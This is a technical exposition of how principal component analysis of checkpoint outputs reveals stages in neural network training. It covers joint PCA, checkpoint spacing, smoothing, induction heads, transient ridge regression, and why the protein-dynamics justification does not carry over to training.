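Separate analyses of two training runs give two sets of components, so a score of 3 on PC1 means something different for each run. Joint trajectory PCA avoids this by pooling the checkpoints from all the runs before finding the components. Carroll and colleagues adapted the method from a 2005 neuroscience study by Briggman and colleagues.

Their 24 runs differed in the number of tasks in the training data, from a single task to an unlimited supply. The procedure has three steps:

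1. Write the output vector of each checkpoint as a row, stack the 2,203 rows of each run into a matrix, and stack the 24 matrices into one matrix F with 52,872 rows.
2. Subtract the mean of all the rows from each row, and find the principal components of F as for a single trajectory.
3. Calculate the scores of every row on the first few of these joint components, and connect the scores of each run in time order.

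The result is 24 curves in the same space. All the curves start at the same point because Carroll and colleagues gave every network the same initial weights. The procedure does not require this, and they note that it would also work for runs that differ only in their random seeds.

Pooling changes what the components describe. If R runs have equal numbers of checkpoints, the joint covariance matrix is

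C = (1/R) Σᵣ Cᵣ + (1/R) Σᵣ (x̄ᵣ − x̄)(x̄ᵣ − x̄)ᵀ

where Cᵣ and x̄ᵣ are the covariance matrix and mean of run r, and x̄ is the mean of all the runs. The first term is the average motion within a run. The second comes entirely from differences between the runs' means. A joint component can therefore have a large variance because the runs differ along it, even if each run moves only a little in that direction.

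Carroll and colleagues also calculated the outputs of two ideal prediction rules on the 512 sequences and projected them onto the same components. One rule is the best possible for a fixed list of tasks, and the other, ridge regression, also works on new tasks. They left these outputs out of the PCA so that the rules could not influence the components. A protein researcher can similarly project an experimental structure onto components computed from a simulation.

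The first two joint components contained only 27.5% of the variance, so a curve can pass close to one of these reference points in the plot and still be far from the rule in other directions. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured distances between the full output vectors.

### Checkpoint spacing

PCA gives every snapshot the same weight, so the spacing of the checkpoints decides how much each part of training counts. If ρ(t) is the density of checkpoints around step t, as a fraction of the total, the covariance matrix is approximately

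C ≈ ∫ ρ(t) (a_t − ā)(a_t − ā)ᵀ dt

where ā is the mean of the snapshots. Linear spacing makes ρ constant. Logarithmic spacing makes it proportional to 1/t, so the 900 steps from 100 to 1,000 count as much as the 90,000 steps from 10,000 to 100,000.

A protein at equilibrium samples the same distribution of shapes throughout a simulation, so if the simulation is long enough, the spacing of the snapshots should make little difference to the covariance matrix. The outputs of a network during training do not come from a fixed distribution, so no spacing of the checkpoints is obviously correct.

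The spacing of checkpoints can greatly change the direction of PC1, even when the training run is the same. Suppose that two outputs start at (0, 0), move straight up to (0, 1) in the first tenth of training, and then move across to (1, 1) at a constant speed during the rest. Linear spacing puts 10% of the checkpoints on the upward part, and PC1 lies at 17° to the horizontal. If the analyst instead puts half the checkpoints there, evenly spread, the angle is 45°. With 90%, it is 73°.

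Carroll and colleagues combined two schedules. One saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The other uses 1,000 logarithmically spaced values, many of which round down to the same step early in training. Their formulas imply the following shares:

| Schedule | Checkpoints | Before step 1,000 | Before step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,501 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Logarithmic | about 710 | 41% | 68% |
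| Combined | 2,203 | 14% | 26% |

They then repeated the analysis with each schedule alone. The logarithmic checkpoints gave curves similar to those of the combined set, but the linear checkpoints gave "fairly different results". They took this to suggest that different kinds of variation dominate over linear time. Some of the visible difference may come from smoothing, which they applied much less to the linear curves than to the other two sets. Even so, the components depend on the schedule as well as the training run, so an interpretation of a component is safer if that component appears under both schedules.

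*Mode Dynamics* analysed changes in weights, and its results depended on checkpoint spacing in a similar way. Using more closely spaced checkpoints shifted the leading directions but raised one measure of how many there were only from 2.0 to 3.0 on average.

An analyst can decide how much each checkpoint counts separately from which checkpoints to save. If checkpoints are logarithmically spaced, the analyst can approximate evenly spaced ones by weighting each checkpoint by the length of training it represents, in both the mean and the covariance matrix. Weighting cannot recover events that happened between checkpoints.

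Widely spaced checkpoints can hide a turn or make a smooth one look sharp, because the plot joins them with straight lines. If a path follows a semicircle but has checkpoints only at its start, middle and end, the plot shows a right-angled corner. With 19 evenly spaced checkpoints, the line turns by only 10° at a time. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so any turn in that interval would look like a corner or disappear.

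Hoogland and colleagues believe that Olsson and colleagues' plots show a sharp point early in training because they include too few checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues used many more checkpoints for their own language model and found a rounded turn. The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies used different models and coordinates. A cleaner test would be to remove most of the checkpoints from a single run and repeat the analysis.

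### Smoothing

Each training step uses a different random batch of examples, so the PC scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Both groups smoothed the scores with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbours. The protein procedure described earlier does not include smoothing, but it matters more here because Hoogland and colleagues study the curvature of the path, which is very sensitive to noise.

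Smoothing can also create curvature. If a path makes a right-angled turn, with coordinates (t, |t|), smoothing it with a kernel of standard deviation σ turns the corner into a rounded bend. The lowest point of the bend lies 0.8σ above the original corner, and the circle that fits it most closely has a radius of 1.25σ, so the analyst's choice of σ determines the size of the circle. Coarse checkpoints have the opposite effect and can make a smooth turn look sharp.

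The kernel's width may also vary over training. Hoogland and colleagues widened theirs roughly threefold over the first 30,000 steps of the language model's training. Carroll and colleagues used a fixed standard deviation of 20. If this counts checkpoints, as seems likely, it spans about 24 training steps near step 100 but about 1,850 near step 100,000, because their combined schedule places later checkpoints further apart. They published the raw curves beside the smoothed ones, so readers can check whether a feature appears in both.

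Hoogland and colleagues took two precautions against mistaking the effects of smoothing for real features. First, they interpreted a turn only if it appeared at the same time in the plots of all three pairs of components. This helps to exclude random wiggles, but smoothing would also round a single sharp corner in the three-dimensional path, and the rounded corner would usually appear in all three plots. Second, they located the point around which the path seemed to turn and measured its distance from the unsmoothed output vectors. This distance should stay nearly constant while the path really circles the point. The second check is stronger because it uses the raw outputs, although the location of the point still comes from the smoothed curves.

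## What the method has shown in transformers

Most of the detailed results on essential dynamics in transformers come from models with fewer than four million weights, thousands of times smaller than a commercial language model. The oldest study covered much larger models. It was meant to explain how language models learn to use context, and PCA was only one of several measurements.

### A turn near the formation of induction heads

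*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) studies in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the same text. The measure is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. A more negative result means the model benefits more from the extra context.

They linked this ability to induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that, at each position in a text, selects earlier positions and copies information from them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Suppose a story has already mentioned "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the next "D", an induction head raises the probability of "urs".

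This takes two layers of attention. A previous-token head in an early layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token, so "urs" carries a record of "D". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to a token with that record.

When Olsson and colleagues applied PCA to the losses on individual tokens, the path in the plane of PC1 and PC2 turned abruptly around the time that induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, had no comparable turn. Hoogland and colleagues note that the turn appeared in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is the best evidence so far that the method works at large scale.

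Induction heads lower the loss on repeated sequences far more than on other tokens, so a path whose coordinates are token losses should turn when the heads form. The turn is therefore not independent evidence that something important happened, but the plots do show that the change was large enough to be visible in the first two components.

### Forms in two small models

Hoogland and colleagues looked for turns of this kind more systematically. They trained a language model with two attention layers only once, on about 5 billion tokens. They trained their regression model from five random seeds but present the essential dynamics of only one.

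| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |

The high share of variance in PC1 means little by itself, since a long random walk in many dimensions also has about 60% of its variance there. Hoogland and colleagues instead based their interpretation on the shape of the path, particularly on what they call forms. A form is a point in output space that the path seems to circle for a while, together with the training step at which this happens. During that time, the network's outputs keep changing, but their distance from the point hardly changes.

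A parabola gives a simple example. Suppose the path is (t, 1 − t²) and the point is (0, ½). The squared distance between them is

t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴

By t = 0.1 the path has moved a fifth of the circle's radius, but the squared distance has risen only from 0.25 to 0.2501. From most other points, such as (0, 0), the squared distance changes in proportion to t² and has already changed by 1%. A form therefore appears as an unusually flat minimum on a plot of distance against time. The definition requires the first three derivatives of the squared distance to be zero.

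To find forms, Hoogland and colleagues looked for steps where the path briefly followed a circle or came to a sharp point in all three planes formed by pairs of components. The centres in the three planes also had to be projections of a single point. The researchers found two forms in the language model, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, and four in the regression model.

This test is stricter than the definition, and a moving path cannot pass it exactly. Let p be the path's score on one component and q the form's coordinate on it. If the squared distance has zero derivatives in all three planes, subtracting one plane from another shows that each component must separately satisfy

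(p − q)p′ = 0

p′² + (p − q)p″ = 0

The upper equation requires the score either to equal the form's coordinate or to have momentarily stopped changing. If p equals q, the lower equation reduces to p′² = 0, so the score must have stopped in that case too. An exact match would therefore require all three scores to stop at once. Even a perfect circle in the plane of PC1 and PC2 is not an exact match, because it looks like a straight line in the other two planes.

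Hoogland and colleagues report that the path as a whole does not stop, so their forms can satisfy the test only approximately. They used the upper equation as a check on the scores that were still changing:

| Form | Component | Network's score | Form's coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, step 7,000 | PC1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language, step 17,700 | PC1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language, step 17,700 | PC2 | 33 | 33 |
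| Regression, step 34,500 | PC3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression, step 106,100 | PC1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression, step 168,900 | PC2 | 68 | 63 |

The agreement is fairly good, but there was no stated threshold for counting a difference as a failure. The flat minima in the distance curves are better evidence, because they test the definition itself.

### Why a path might circle a point

A network might circle a point because it has partly learned a useful but imperfect rule. Hoogland and colleagues describe a toy model in which some inputs have a "heuristic", a set of suboptimal outputs that are easy to reach by changing the weights. The gradient of the loss then has two main parts. One moves the network towards the heuristic on those inputs, and the other improves its predictions on other inputs.

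If the network learns the heuristic quickly and everything else slowly, its distance from the heuristic soon reaches a minimum while the rest of its behaviour continues to improve. The total loss need not level off, and in the language model it fell smoothly through both forms. This distinguishes a form from a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero and training slows down.

The toy model shows that forms could arise this way, but it does not predict them. A minimum is normally quadratic, like the bottom of a parabola, so Hoogland and colleagues had to assume the flatter kind that the definition requires.

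### What the language forms seem to encode

A form is a set of outputs, so Hoogland and colleagues could examine it as if it were a network. For the language model, a form has one number for each of the 10,000 positions in the test texts. They looked at the positions with the most extreme values.

In the form at step 7,000, high values tended to occur where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word. Low values tended to occur where the next token continues the current word, as in "pl" followed by "aint" in "plaintiff". Both groups had exceptions. Hoogland and colleagues informally summarise the pattern as a heuristic for keeping words short, and acknowledge that a finer classification might reveal more structure.

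The form at step 17,700 had extreme values at induction patterns, places where a pair of tokens from earlier in the text is about to repeat. In one example, the text mentions "Europa" and reaches "Europ" again 56 tokens later. Strongly negative values were harder to explain. The first five examples all involved a repeated character that software displays when it cannot decode a symbol.

The coordinates of the two forms help to show how much each interpretation adds to the principal components:

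| Form | Coordinates on PC1, PC2, PC3 | Share of squared length on each |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7,000 | (99, −5, 14) | 98%, 0.2%, 2% |
| Step 17,700 | (−21, 33, 30) | 18%, 45%, 37% |

The form at step 7,000 points almost exactly along PC1, and Hoogland and colleagues note that the two look similar. The finding about new words is therefore mostly a finding about PC1, and an analyst could have made it without looking for forms. The form at step 17,700 is the better example of a form revealing something that a single component does not, because it combines all three components and the measure of induction patterns distinguishes it from PC2.

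These results also complicate the comparison with Olsson and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues identify the turn in Olsson's analysis with part of the form at step 7,000. But in Hoogland's model, that form seems to be about word boundaries, and the induction heads developed later, between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Only the previous-token heads, the first half of the induction mechanism, were starting to develop at step 7,000. The two turns may be the same event, but one analysis used losses and the other used logits, so their similar shape is weak evidence that they are.

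### Forms and changes in the loss landscape

Hoogland and colleagues compared the forms with stage boundaries from another measurement, the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC describes how the loss changes around the network's current weights and can be thought of as an effective number of parameters. A weight contributes ½ if it affects the loss quadratically, ¼ if it affects the loss only through its fourth power, and nothing if it has no effect. A falling LLC therefore suggests the network is becoming simpler.

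They estimated the LLC throughout training by sampling weights near each checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose. They placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off and looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Language model stage | Steps | What developed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
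| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The regression model first predicted roughly zero for every input, which is the best guess without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. From then until step 320,000, it improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights in its normalisation layers went to zero.

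The forms match some of the boundaries:

| Form | Path stays near a circle | Nearest LLC boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 6,500 |
| Language, 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 | 17,000 |
| Regression, 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | 1,000 |
| Regression, 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | 40,000 |
| Regression, 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | 126,000 |
| Regression, 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | 126,000 |

Both language forms fall close to their stage boundaries. In the regression model, the forms at steps 34,500 and 106,100 match their boundaries reasonably well, but the earliest form comes at two and a half times the step number of its boundary. The last form falls well inside a stage that runs from step 126,000 to step 320,000, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may mark a substage. With a looser definition of a plateau, they find four more possible boundaries, but the one nearest to the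 last form is at step 220,000.

Essential dynamics also missed two of the four boundaries in the language model. One was at step 900, where the model finished learning to predict from the current token alone and began to use the positions of tokens. The model's behaviour clearly changed there, so the absence of a form does not rule out a change.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Hoogland and colleagues treated a form near a boundary as support for that boundary without setting a maximum distance in advance or calculating how often unrelated turning points would fall equally close. They acknowledge that random drift can also produce turning points. They did not interpret any of the regression model's forms, so only timing links those forms to what the network was learning.

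### The revised paper

The later, retitled version of the study keeps the two models, the LLC and the same stage boundaries. Its main text contains no forms and no PCA of the training path, and it no longer cites Amadei and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues now cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on how hard it is to study the loss landscape with dimensionality reduction.

The main text does not explain the removal, so it would be wrong to read it as a retraction. The removal had little effect on the paper's argument, because the paper had always used the LLC to set the stage boundaries and the forms only as supporting evidence. The revision also reports similar stages with other random seeds, but the results for the forms rest on one run of each model and appear only in the earlier version.

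### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to a case where they knew two possible solutions in advance. In their version of the regression problem, each task is a list t of eight numbers, and y is the inner product of t and x plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.125. A network receives 15 examples before its last prediction.

Task diversity, the number of tasks in a network's training data, ranged from 1 to 32,768 across 23 of the 24 networks. The other network received a new task for every sequence.

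One way to solve the problem is ridge regression, which estimates the task from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, Y contains the corresponding outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero so that it doesn't fit the noise too closely when there are few examples. Ridge regression is the best possible method if each sequence has a new task.

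The other solution is to memorise the list of training tasks and work out which one is in use. Carroll and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE. It takes an average of the tasks on the list, with each task t_m weighted by

exp(−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − t_m · xⱼ)²)

A task that fits the examples poorly gets almost no weight. This method is the best possible for tasks on the list, but it can fail badly on others.

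For example, suppose each task is a single number, the training list contains only 1 and −1, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.6. The memorising predictor gives task 1 about 15,000 times the weight of task −1, so its estimate is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 0.6/1.125, or about 0.53. The memorising predictor is much more accurate than ridge regression if the true task is 1, but much less accurate if it is a new task such as 0.5.

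As the list grows, its tasks cover the range of possibilities more densely, and the two methods give increasingly similar answers. Memorising then requires more information for a smaller gain in accuracy.

### Paths that bend towards ridge regression

At the end of training, the 12 networks with 128 or fewer tasks behaved approximately like the memorising predictor. The ten with 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. The other two, with 182 and 256 tasks, finished between these methods, and their loss was still falling slowly.

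Some of the networks that ended up memorising had first resembled ridge regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had already seen signs of this in 2024, and Carroll and colleagues named it "transient ridge". With between 16 and 128 tasks, a network's loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised in its training tasks. The lowest point came later when there were more tasks to memorise:

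| Number of tasks | Step with lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |

The joint PCA shows the same sequence as a set of curves. Networks trained on very few tasks move directly towards the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks increases, the path bends further towards ridge regression before turning away. Above the threshold, the path goes to ridge regression and stays there.

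The first two components account for only 27.5% of the variance, far less than in the single-run analyses, but PC2 has a clear interpretation. It roughly follows the difference between the memorising predictor and ridge regression, although the PCA data included neither. The PC2 scores also change direction when the loss on new tasks is lowest. PC1 mostly follows the loss on the one task all the networks shared, so it serves as a measure of progress through training.

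Carroll and colleagues supported this interpretation by examining which predictions contribute to each component. Before the network has seen eight examples, it has too little information to determine the eight numbers in a task, so prior knowledge of the list matters most. The two methods differ mainly in the first five predictions. PC2 depends most on the third, fourth and fifth, and PC4 mainly on later ones.

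The match is probably due largely to the choice of runs. Twelve networks finished near one method and ten near the other, so the difference between these endpoints adds variance to the pooled data. A component that separates the methods is therefore unsurprising, and an analysis of a single network might not find it. The bend is more informative, because a network trained on 64 tasks could have moved directly to the memorising predictor, as those with very few tasks did, but it moved towards ridge regression first.

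Distances between the full output vectors, which do not depend on the two-dimensional plot, indicate that the intermediate networks approximated ridge regression at the step where their loss on new tasks was lowest.

The loss on new tasks would have revealed transient ridge without PCA. PCA also shows that the network's predictions on a familiar task change at the same time, so the effect is not confined to unfamiliar inputs. Random drift can bend a path too, so Carroll and colleagues treat the turn as meaningful only because it agrees with the loss on new tasks.

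Repeating the study with three smaller architectures gave very similar scores over time, though the smaller models stopped memorising at a slightly lower task diversity. The main limitation is that all 24 networks in the main experiment started from the same weights, with one run for each number of tasks. Every sequence in the PCA comes from one task, so the analysis cannot establish that a network behaves like ridge regression on all inputs.

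The timing of the bend may also help explain why the linear checkpoint schedule gave different results. For the network with 16 tasks, only 26 of the 1,501 linear checkpoints come before the step with the lowest loss on new tasks.

### Why the networks might change solution

PCA describes the change from ridge regression to memorising but does not explain it. Carroll and colleagues propose that training balances accuracy against complexity, and that the balance shifts towards accuracy as training continues. They take the idea from a result in Bayesian statistics, where the preference between two solutions depends on their losses and LLCs. If memorising has a loss lower by Δℓ and an LLC higher by Δλ, then after n samples the simpler solution is preferable, to a first approximation, as long as

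n Δℓ < Δλ log n

The left side grows faster than the right, so the more accurate solution is eventually preferred. With a loss difference of 0.01 and an LLC difference of 20, for example, the preference changes at about 20,000 samples. More training tasks make the loss difference smaller and the memorising solution more complex, and both effects delay the change.

The measurements partly match what Carroll and colleagues expected. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rises with the number of tasks and overtakes that of the ridge networks at about the point where transient ridge begins. Contrary to their expectation, however, it stops rising above 32 tasks. They suggest that these networks may have memorised their tasks incompletely.

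The theory also predicts that every network trained on a finite list of tasks will eventually memorise it, but those with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of doing so within 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the networks were too small, the training was too short, or the later weights were too resistant to change. They also stress that the formula describes Bayesian inference and that its connection with gradient-based training is still uncertain.

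### Many image classifiers on one manifold

Carroll and colleagues compared networks trained on different data. In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Mao, Griniasty, Teoh and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on the same task but varied their architecture, size, optimiser, form of regularisation and initial weights. They followed each network's predictions during training.

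One study used a relative of PCA that starts from distances between probability distributions rather than between logits. The predictions of all the networks stayed close to the same low-dimensional manifold (a smooth curve, surface, or higher-dimensional equivalent). Networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths, but the other choices made little difference. Larger networks moved along a similar manifold to smaller ones, but faster.

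A low-dimensional manifold can span an essential subspace with more dimensions than the manifold itself. A circle is one-dimensional because a single number specifies a position on it, but PCA needs two components to describe it. A curve that keeps bending in new directions can need many more.

Some similarity between the paths is also expected, because classifiers usually start with nearly equal probabilities for every class and successful ones end by giving most of the probability to the same correct labels. However, these shared endpoints cannot explain the whole result. Mao and colleagues also started some networks from very different predictions and found that they approached the solution along a similar manifold.

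## Why the small directions could be ignored in proteins, and whether they can be in training

Amadei and colleagues justified leaving out a protein's small components with a proof in two appendices to the 1993 paper. They started from a fact about covariance matrices, then used the physics of thermal equilibrium to treat each small direction as a stiff spring, and concluded that the large motions obey their own equations. The physics doesn't apply to a training run, though the fact about matrices does, since it holds for any trajectory.

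### A nearly constant combination gives a nearly zero eigenvalue

Suppose that some combination of the coordinates hardly changes during a trajectory. Let g be a vector of length 1 containing the coefficients of this combination, and suppose that the size of g · (x − x̄) never exceeds a small number δ. Multiplying the covariance matrix by g gives

Cg = ⟨(x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ⟩ g = ⟨(x − x̄) [g · (x − x̄)]⟩

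where the angle brackets mean an average over the snapshots. The factor in square brackets is at most δ in size, so Cg shrinks to zero as δ does. In the limit, g is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue zero. If P independent combinations are nearly constant, C has P eigenvalues near zero. The reverse also holds, because the eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

Real constraints are often curved. A rigid bond, for example, keeps an atom on a sphere around its neighbour. Amadei and colleagues therefore replaced each constraint with its flat tangent at the mean structure, an approximation that works only for small motions. If a point on a circle swings by up to 0.1 radians either way, its variance along the circle is about 1,500 times its variance across it, and the constraint shows up in PCA as a small eigenvalue. If the point travels evenly around the whole circle, the variance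 is the same in both directions, so no eigenvalue is small even though the constraint is exact.

The same algebra applies to a network's outputs. If an analyst keeps all the logits at one position in a text and subtracts their mean from each, the results always add up to zero, so PCA returns a zero eigenvalue. Log-probabilities satisfy a curved constraint instead, because the probabilities must add up to 1. PCA can miss that constraint when the probabilities change a lot.

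A small eigenvalue shows that a combination changed little during the recording, but not whether anything prevented it from changing more. Amadei and colleagues needed physics to distinguish a combination that was constrained from one that just happened not to change much.

### From narrow Gaussians to stiff springs

The Boltzmann distribution is the exponential rule that explains why a stiff spring gives a narrow Gaussian. It also lets a researcher infer a structure's energy from how often a protein at equilibrium takes that structure.

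Write ξ for the scores on the leading components and s for the scores on all the others. In the lysozyme simulation, the small scores appeared to have narrow, independent Gaussian distributions with variances λᵢ. Under the Boltzmann distribution, this requires an energy of approximately

V(ξ, s) ≈ V(ξ, 0) + ½ Σᵢ (k_BT/λᵢ) sᵢ²

Each term in the sum is the energy of a spring with stiffness k_BT/λᵢ. At 300 K, k_BT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, so a standard deviation of 0.1 nanometres gives a stiffness of about 250 kilojoules per mole per square nanometre, and one of 0.01 nanometres gives 25,000. The variance in a direction can thus be used to calculate the energy needed to push the protein further that way.

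The formula also requires the stiffness to stay the same wherever the protein is in the essential subspace. If the stiffness k of a spring depended on ξ, averaging over its fluctuations would give the large motions an effective energy of

V(ξ, 0) + ½ k_BT ln k(ξ)

and the protein would favour regions where the spring is loose. Independent Gaussians rule this out. A protein that moved between loose and stiff regions would produce a mixture of wide and narrow Gaussians, which is not itself a Gaussian.

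### From springs to fixed constraints

Stiffer springs keep the small scores closer to zero, so fixing them at zero matters less. With those scores fixed, the energy depends only on ξ.

The atoms' masses cause one complication. The components are perpendicular in ordinary distance, but atoms of different mass respond differently to the same force, so the accelerations along ξ and s can still be linked. Amadei and colleagues replaced the axes for s with slanted ones that separate the two sets of accelerations. The large motions then obey

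Γ ξ″ = −∇V(ξ, 0)

where ξ″ is the acceleration and Γ is a table of effective masses with one row and column for each leading component. The small directions no longer appear. The equation is exact only for infinitely stiff springs, and it depends on the Boltzmann distribution, because that is where the springs came from.

### Several wells instead of one

The 1993 argument allows the energy in the essential subspace to have any shape. *A Kinetic Model for the Internal Motions of Proteins* (Amadei, de Groot and colleagues, 1999) investigates that shape using simulations of two small proteins, initiation factor 1 and the B1 domain of protein G.

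For the protein G domain, they took 20 structures from the simulation and moved each to a nearby energy minimum. They then calculated how the protein would fluctuate in a parabolic well around each minimum, and did the same for the crystal structure. To compare two sets of ten leading directions, they used an average squared inner product, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

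| Wells | Overlap with first half of simulation | Overlap with second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (crystal structure) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10, from structures 1 picosecond apart | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 10, from structures 100 picoseconds apart | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| All 20 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The overlap between the two halves of the simulation was 0.65. The combined wells therefore matched each half almost as well as the halves matched each other, while a single well matched them less well.

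They also started many short simulations from structures with similar leading scores and measured how quickly the scores on the first three components spread out. After an initial time t₀ of 0.1 picoseconds, the mean squared displacement grew by

2D(t − t₀) + Aτ(1 − exp(−(t − t₀)/τ))

The scores spread quickly at first and then settled to a slower rate set by the diffusion constant D. The change took about τ = 2.2 picoseconds in initiation factor 1 and 2.8 in the protein G domain. The proposed explanation is that the protein first explores one well and then wanders between wells, which is slower because all the other coordinates have to adjust to each new well.

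Treating the small directions as fixed constraints leaves out the friction they create by acting as a bath. An equation that omits them may therefore give the right energies but the wrong speed.

The 1999 measurements also show that motion along the small directions is fast. In the protein G domain, components 9 to 11 took about 50 picoseconds to reach their full spread, components 19 to 21 took about 15, and components from the 50th onwards took no more than 1. Motion along the small directions can therefore settle many times over while the large motions barely change, so it is reasonable to average over the small directions.

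### Why a training run does not reveal springs

The time a protein spends in a structure measures that structure's energy only because the protein keeps returning to it, and a network in training generally does not return to earlier weights. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) analysed 51 checkpoints of a transformer, measuring how far the weights had moved from the start of training, and found that one direction dominated the path in each block of the network. Measuring from the start instead of from the mean favours this result, because a steady drift from 0 to 1 has a mean squared distance of 1/3 from its start but only 1/12 from its mean. Even so, the dominant motion was a long drift rather than a fluctuation around a resting point.

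On a one-way path, the variance depends on when a change happens. Suppose two outputs each jump from 0 to 1 and stay there. If the first jumps after 1% of the checkpoints, its variance is about 0.01. If the second jumps halfway through, its variance is 0.25. The spring formula would make the first output about 25 times as stiff as the second, even though both made the same change and no restoring force acted on either.

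The formula also needs a temperature. The nearest equivalent in training is the noise from random batches of examples, which depends partly on the learning rate (the size of each step). Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0 to 0.003 over the first 50,000 of 150,000 steps. For their regression model, Hoogland and colleagues raised it during the first half of training and lowered it during the second. The "temperature" therefore changed during both recordings. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) accordingly treats networks in training as systems far from equilibrium.

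Without the springs, nothing in the covariance matrix justifies fixing the small directions, because a small movement can control a large one. Suppose a coordinate z changes at each step by the value of another coordinate, s, and s is 0.001 for 1,000 steps in the middle of a 10,000-step run and zero the rest of the time. Then z rises from 0 to 1 during those 1,000 steps, and its variance is more than two million times that of s. Yet if an analyst fixed s at its average value, z would rise steadily over the whole run instead of suddenly in the middle.

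Output vectors raise a further problem because they do not contain the full state of the network. If a network trains on a fixed set of inputs with a squared-error loss and very small steps, its outputs f change according to

df/dt = −K(f − y)

where y contains the correct answers and K is a matrix that depends on the current weights. Two networks can have the same outputs on these inputs but different weights, and so learn different things next. The outputs have an equation of their own only if K stays nearly constant, which is a good approximation for some very wide networks but not for networks in general.

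### Steep and flat directions late in training

The spring argument might still work late in training, when the loss has almost stopped falling. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, tested this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They applied PCA to the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers, over a window of ten passes through the training data.

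PC1 still drifted steadily. Moving along it made the network more confident in the correct answers, so the loss could keep falling. The other components behaved like random walks, and 35 of them held more than 90% of the variance outside PC1. This resembles the lysozyme result.

Feng and Tu then measured the flatness F of the loss in each direction, defined as the width of the region in which the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its minimum. They found that the variance was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, so a direction twice as flat had about a sixteenth of the variance. For springs at a fixed temperature, the variance would be proportional to F², and a direction twice as flat would have four times the variance. In training, the directions with the least motion were the flattest, the opposite of near-constraints.

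*Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts this result with the Boltzmann distribution that would apply if the loss acted as an energy. The two differ because heat acts on every direction of a protein at the same temperature, while the noise from random batches of data can disturb some weights much more than others.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, consider a weight x in a valley with loss ½ax², where a is the steepness. With learning rate η and gradient noise of variance σ_g², the variance of x settles when

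σ² = (1 − ηa)²σ² + η²σ_g²

For small ηa, the solution is σ² ≈ ησ_g²/(2a). The relation between variance and steepness therefore depends on the noise:

| Variance of the gradient noise | Variance of x in a direction four times as steep |
|---|---|
| Same in every direction | One quarter |
| Proportional to a | The same |
| Proportional to a² | Four times as large |

Only the top row matches a protein. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reviews Feng and Tu's result and studies that predict equal variance in all directions, as in the middle row.

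Feng and Tu attribute their result to the weights not having settled. In their account, the loss was already so small that the pull towards the minimum was weak, and the variance mostly reflected the strength of the noise. But waiting longer would not necessarily restore the protein relation. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derived a similar inverse relation for a two-layer linear network whose fluctuations had become stationary. So even in a steady state, a small variance does not necessarily indicate a stiff direction.

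It may still be safe to ignore the small directions that Feng and Tu found, because moving along them hardly changes the loss. This reason is unrelated to constraints, and it had to come from measuring the loss in each direction because the covariance matrix doesn't show how the loss changes.

### Snapshots and coordinates

The protein studies also had much better data on the small directions. The lysozyme simulation in water has far more snapshots than α-carbon coordinates, while a typical training run has far fewer checkpoints than output coordinates:

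| Trajectory | Snapshots | Coordinates | Directions certain to have zero variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysozyme in water, α-carbons | about 18,000 | 387 | none from lack of snapshots |
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 500 | 10,000 | at least 9,501 |
| Regression model, Hoogland and colleagues | 5,000 | 81,920 | at least 76,921 |
| One regression run, Carroll and colleagues | 2,203 | 8,192 | at least 5,990 |
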